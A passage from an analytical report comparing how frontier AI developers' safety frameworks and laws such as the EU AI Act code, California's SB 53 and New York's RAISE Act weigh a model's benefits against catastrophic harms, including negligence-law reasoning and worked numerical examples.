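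GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judges it better for the company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's policy will have helped increase the danger from rivals, which is the justification for the policy.

### Other developers' frameworks

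The safety frameworks that five other large developers published in 2025 rely mainly on the baseline and contain much less about benefits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. OpenAI may relax this requirement if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

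Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a company body to approve the safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability before its general release. Google DeepMind has also argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers adopt them too. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce that risk. The decision therefore depends partly on whether an attacker could do the same thing without the model. Microsoft also considers what a model adds to existing tools, and promises to pause if it can't reduce a risk enough.

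xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a simple test score. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. An inspector could check that easily, but it measures neither how much harm those answers would do nor how many useful answers the same filter would block.

Benefits still enter these rules indirectly, through clauses about rivals. When a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. That is a reason to relax them only if they also prevent some benefits, such as revenue or help for honest users.

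### Europe's acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which leaves out benefits. The Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. One way to meet those duties is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice.

Developers who sign the code's chapter on safety and security must decide in advance how they will judge whether each such risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that may fail, and should go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

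At this step, the code requires developers to assess risk, but not to subtract benefits. It also doesn't set an acceptable number of deaths. Developers choose their own criteria and must justify them to the EU's AI Office, so benefits could still influence where they put the tiers. Koessler and colleagues favour roughly this arrangement, in which benefits matter when setting the threshold and much less when deciding whether to release a finished model. The weakness is that the developer still sets the threshold.

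### The missing words in American law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and they face penalties if they don't follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. SB 53 therefore considers what information people could get without the model, but it neither subtracts benefits nor forbids a release because the risk is too high.

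A developer could write a benefit test into its framework and would then have to follow it. Anthropic, however, keeps its legal duties separate from its policy, which leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to other compliance documents. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, has criticised the company for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If California enforces that framework rather than the policy, Anthropic's promise to weigh risks against benefits may be voluntary in practice.

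New York came closer to a real limit with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced much of the bill with rules modelled on California's. California's governor had vetoed a bill with similar wording, SB 1047, in 2024.

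Those words would probably have let benefits in. American courts use "unreasonable risk" in negligence cases, where a victim claims that someone failed to take proper care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reduced the question to a formula:

a precaution is required when its burden < probability of harm × size of harm

The burden of a precaution can include what society loses from it as well as what the defendant pays for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, calls a risk unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act or of the way someone carried it out. It also lists as a factor whether a less dangerous course would have served the same purpose.

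Hand's test is in effect the earlier rule for choosing restrictions. For restricted access at level 4, the burden is the forgone benefit of 35 and the harm avoided is 320, so a developer who released the model without restrictions would fail the test.

The phrase alone wouldn't have guaranteed this reading, however. In American chemicals law, deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" used to involve weighing costs, but Congress added words that now exclude them. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to ignore benefits, or to count only some of them, also has to say so in the law.

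Negligence law still applies to AI companies in both states without the ban. A hospital could sue after an AI-assisted attack and argue that the developer should have vetted its users. But the hospital would have to show that the lack of vetting led to the attack, even though a criminal carried it out. A court would also hear the case only after patients had been hurt. For a pandemic that killed millions, a lawsuit would be close to useless, since no company could pay the damages.

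Congress may still replace the state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared would have overridden significant parts of them, and Calvin complained that it would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied by defending the company's record, citing SB 53 and the delayed release of Mythos among other costly choices. According to Mathur, Amodei's newer proposal would require outside testing and let regulators block both releases and internal use when they found the risks unacceptable. The proposal's effect would depend heavily on whether "unacceptable" meant a limit on harm or a balance of harm and benefit.

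The policies and laws treat benefits as follows:

| Policy or law | What it sets against the harm | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | An unspecified acceptable level | Before training or deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3 | All benefits, and sometimes rivals' risks | In periodic reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rivals' safeguards, in some cases | When choosing safeguards |
| Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | What is possible without the model | When assessing a model |
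| EU Code of Practice | Criteria the developer must justify | Before assessing a model |
| SB 53 | Information already available elsewhere | When defining the risk |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Probably the burden of precautions | Before deployment |

### A developer that marks its own work

The obvious objection to a test like Anthropic's is that the company profits from passing it. Anthropic has filed to sell its shares to the public, and a finding just before the sale that the risks outweighed the benefits would be very expensive. The Financial Times reported on the eve of the sale that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item.

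A test that weighs benefits against harms can pass the wrong models even when developers are honest. Unrestricted release at level 4 causes 400 deaths and brings benefits worth 350. A developer that overestimates the benefits by 15% will put them at just over 400, and the model will pass. When benefits and harms are close and several teams make honest but noisy estimates, the models that pass will tend to be those whose teams overestimated the benefits.

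Timing makes this worse, because the determination comes after customers depend on the models and investors have paid for the next ones. Anthropic publishes it every few months, and in February the company judged development and deployment "to date". Its policy requires it to discuss significantly more capable new models between reports, but that discussion covers how those models change the risk analysis.

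It would help if, before training a model, a developer wrote down which benefits it will count (confirmed software fixes, for example), who will measure them, and what result would make it hold the model back. For safeguards, Anthropic has instead replaced fixed lists for future models with a general requirement for strong arguments, because it found the lists too rigid. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. Applying the same flexibility to benefits gives a developer even more freedom, since there is so little data to contradict its claims.

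Outside review could catch some of the errors. Anthropic's reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The policy asks for reviewers who know how to test for dangerous abilities, and they may not know how to estimate benefits, such as the number of weeks a vaccine team saved by using a model. A review of benefits would need health economists and people who maintain software.

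The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. The review may reveal mistakes, but it is hardly independent.

Regulators could set the exchange rate between money and lives, which is the easiest part of the calculation to manipulate. At the official American value of $14.2 million per death, the economic gains at level 4 offset 100 deaths. A developer that chose $5 million instead could claim that the same gains offset 284 deaths, turning a net harm of 50 deaths into a net benefit of 134. With a fixed rate, the developer would report patches, income and vaccine delays, and the regulator would convert them. Governments aren't neutral either, because they want tax revenue and a lead over other countries, but an official rate is public and applies to every company.

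In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". He argues that developers and governments can change the size of the risks, so how they build AI also matters. This is a good argument for comparing safeguards, but it is in tension with the Risk Reports of his own company, Anthropic. Those reports assess whether Anthropic's existence as a frontier developer does more good than harm, and never compare the benefits under different safeguards.

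Leaving benefits out of the policy wouldn't remove self-interest, though. A company that promises "acceptable" risk has to decide what is acceptable, and it is unlikely to do so without considering what the model is for. Under version 2.2, Anthropic made that judgement without having to publish a list of benefits. Under version 3, thezvi could see which benefits Anthropic claimed and say publicly that he had hoped for more. A published judgement with no numbers is still easy to get wrong, but outsiders can object to it.
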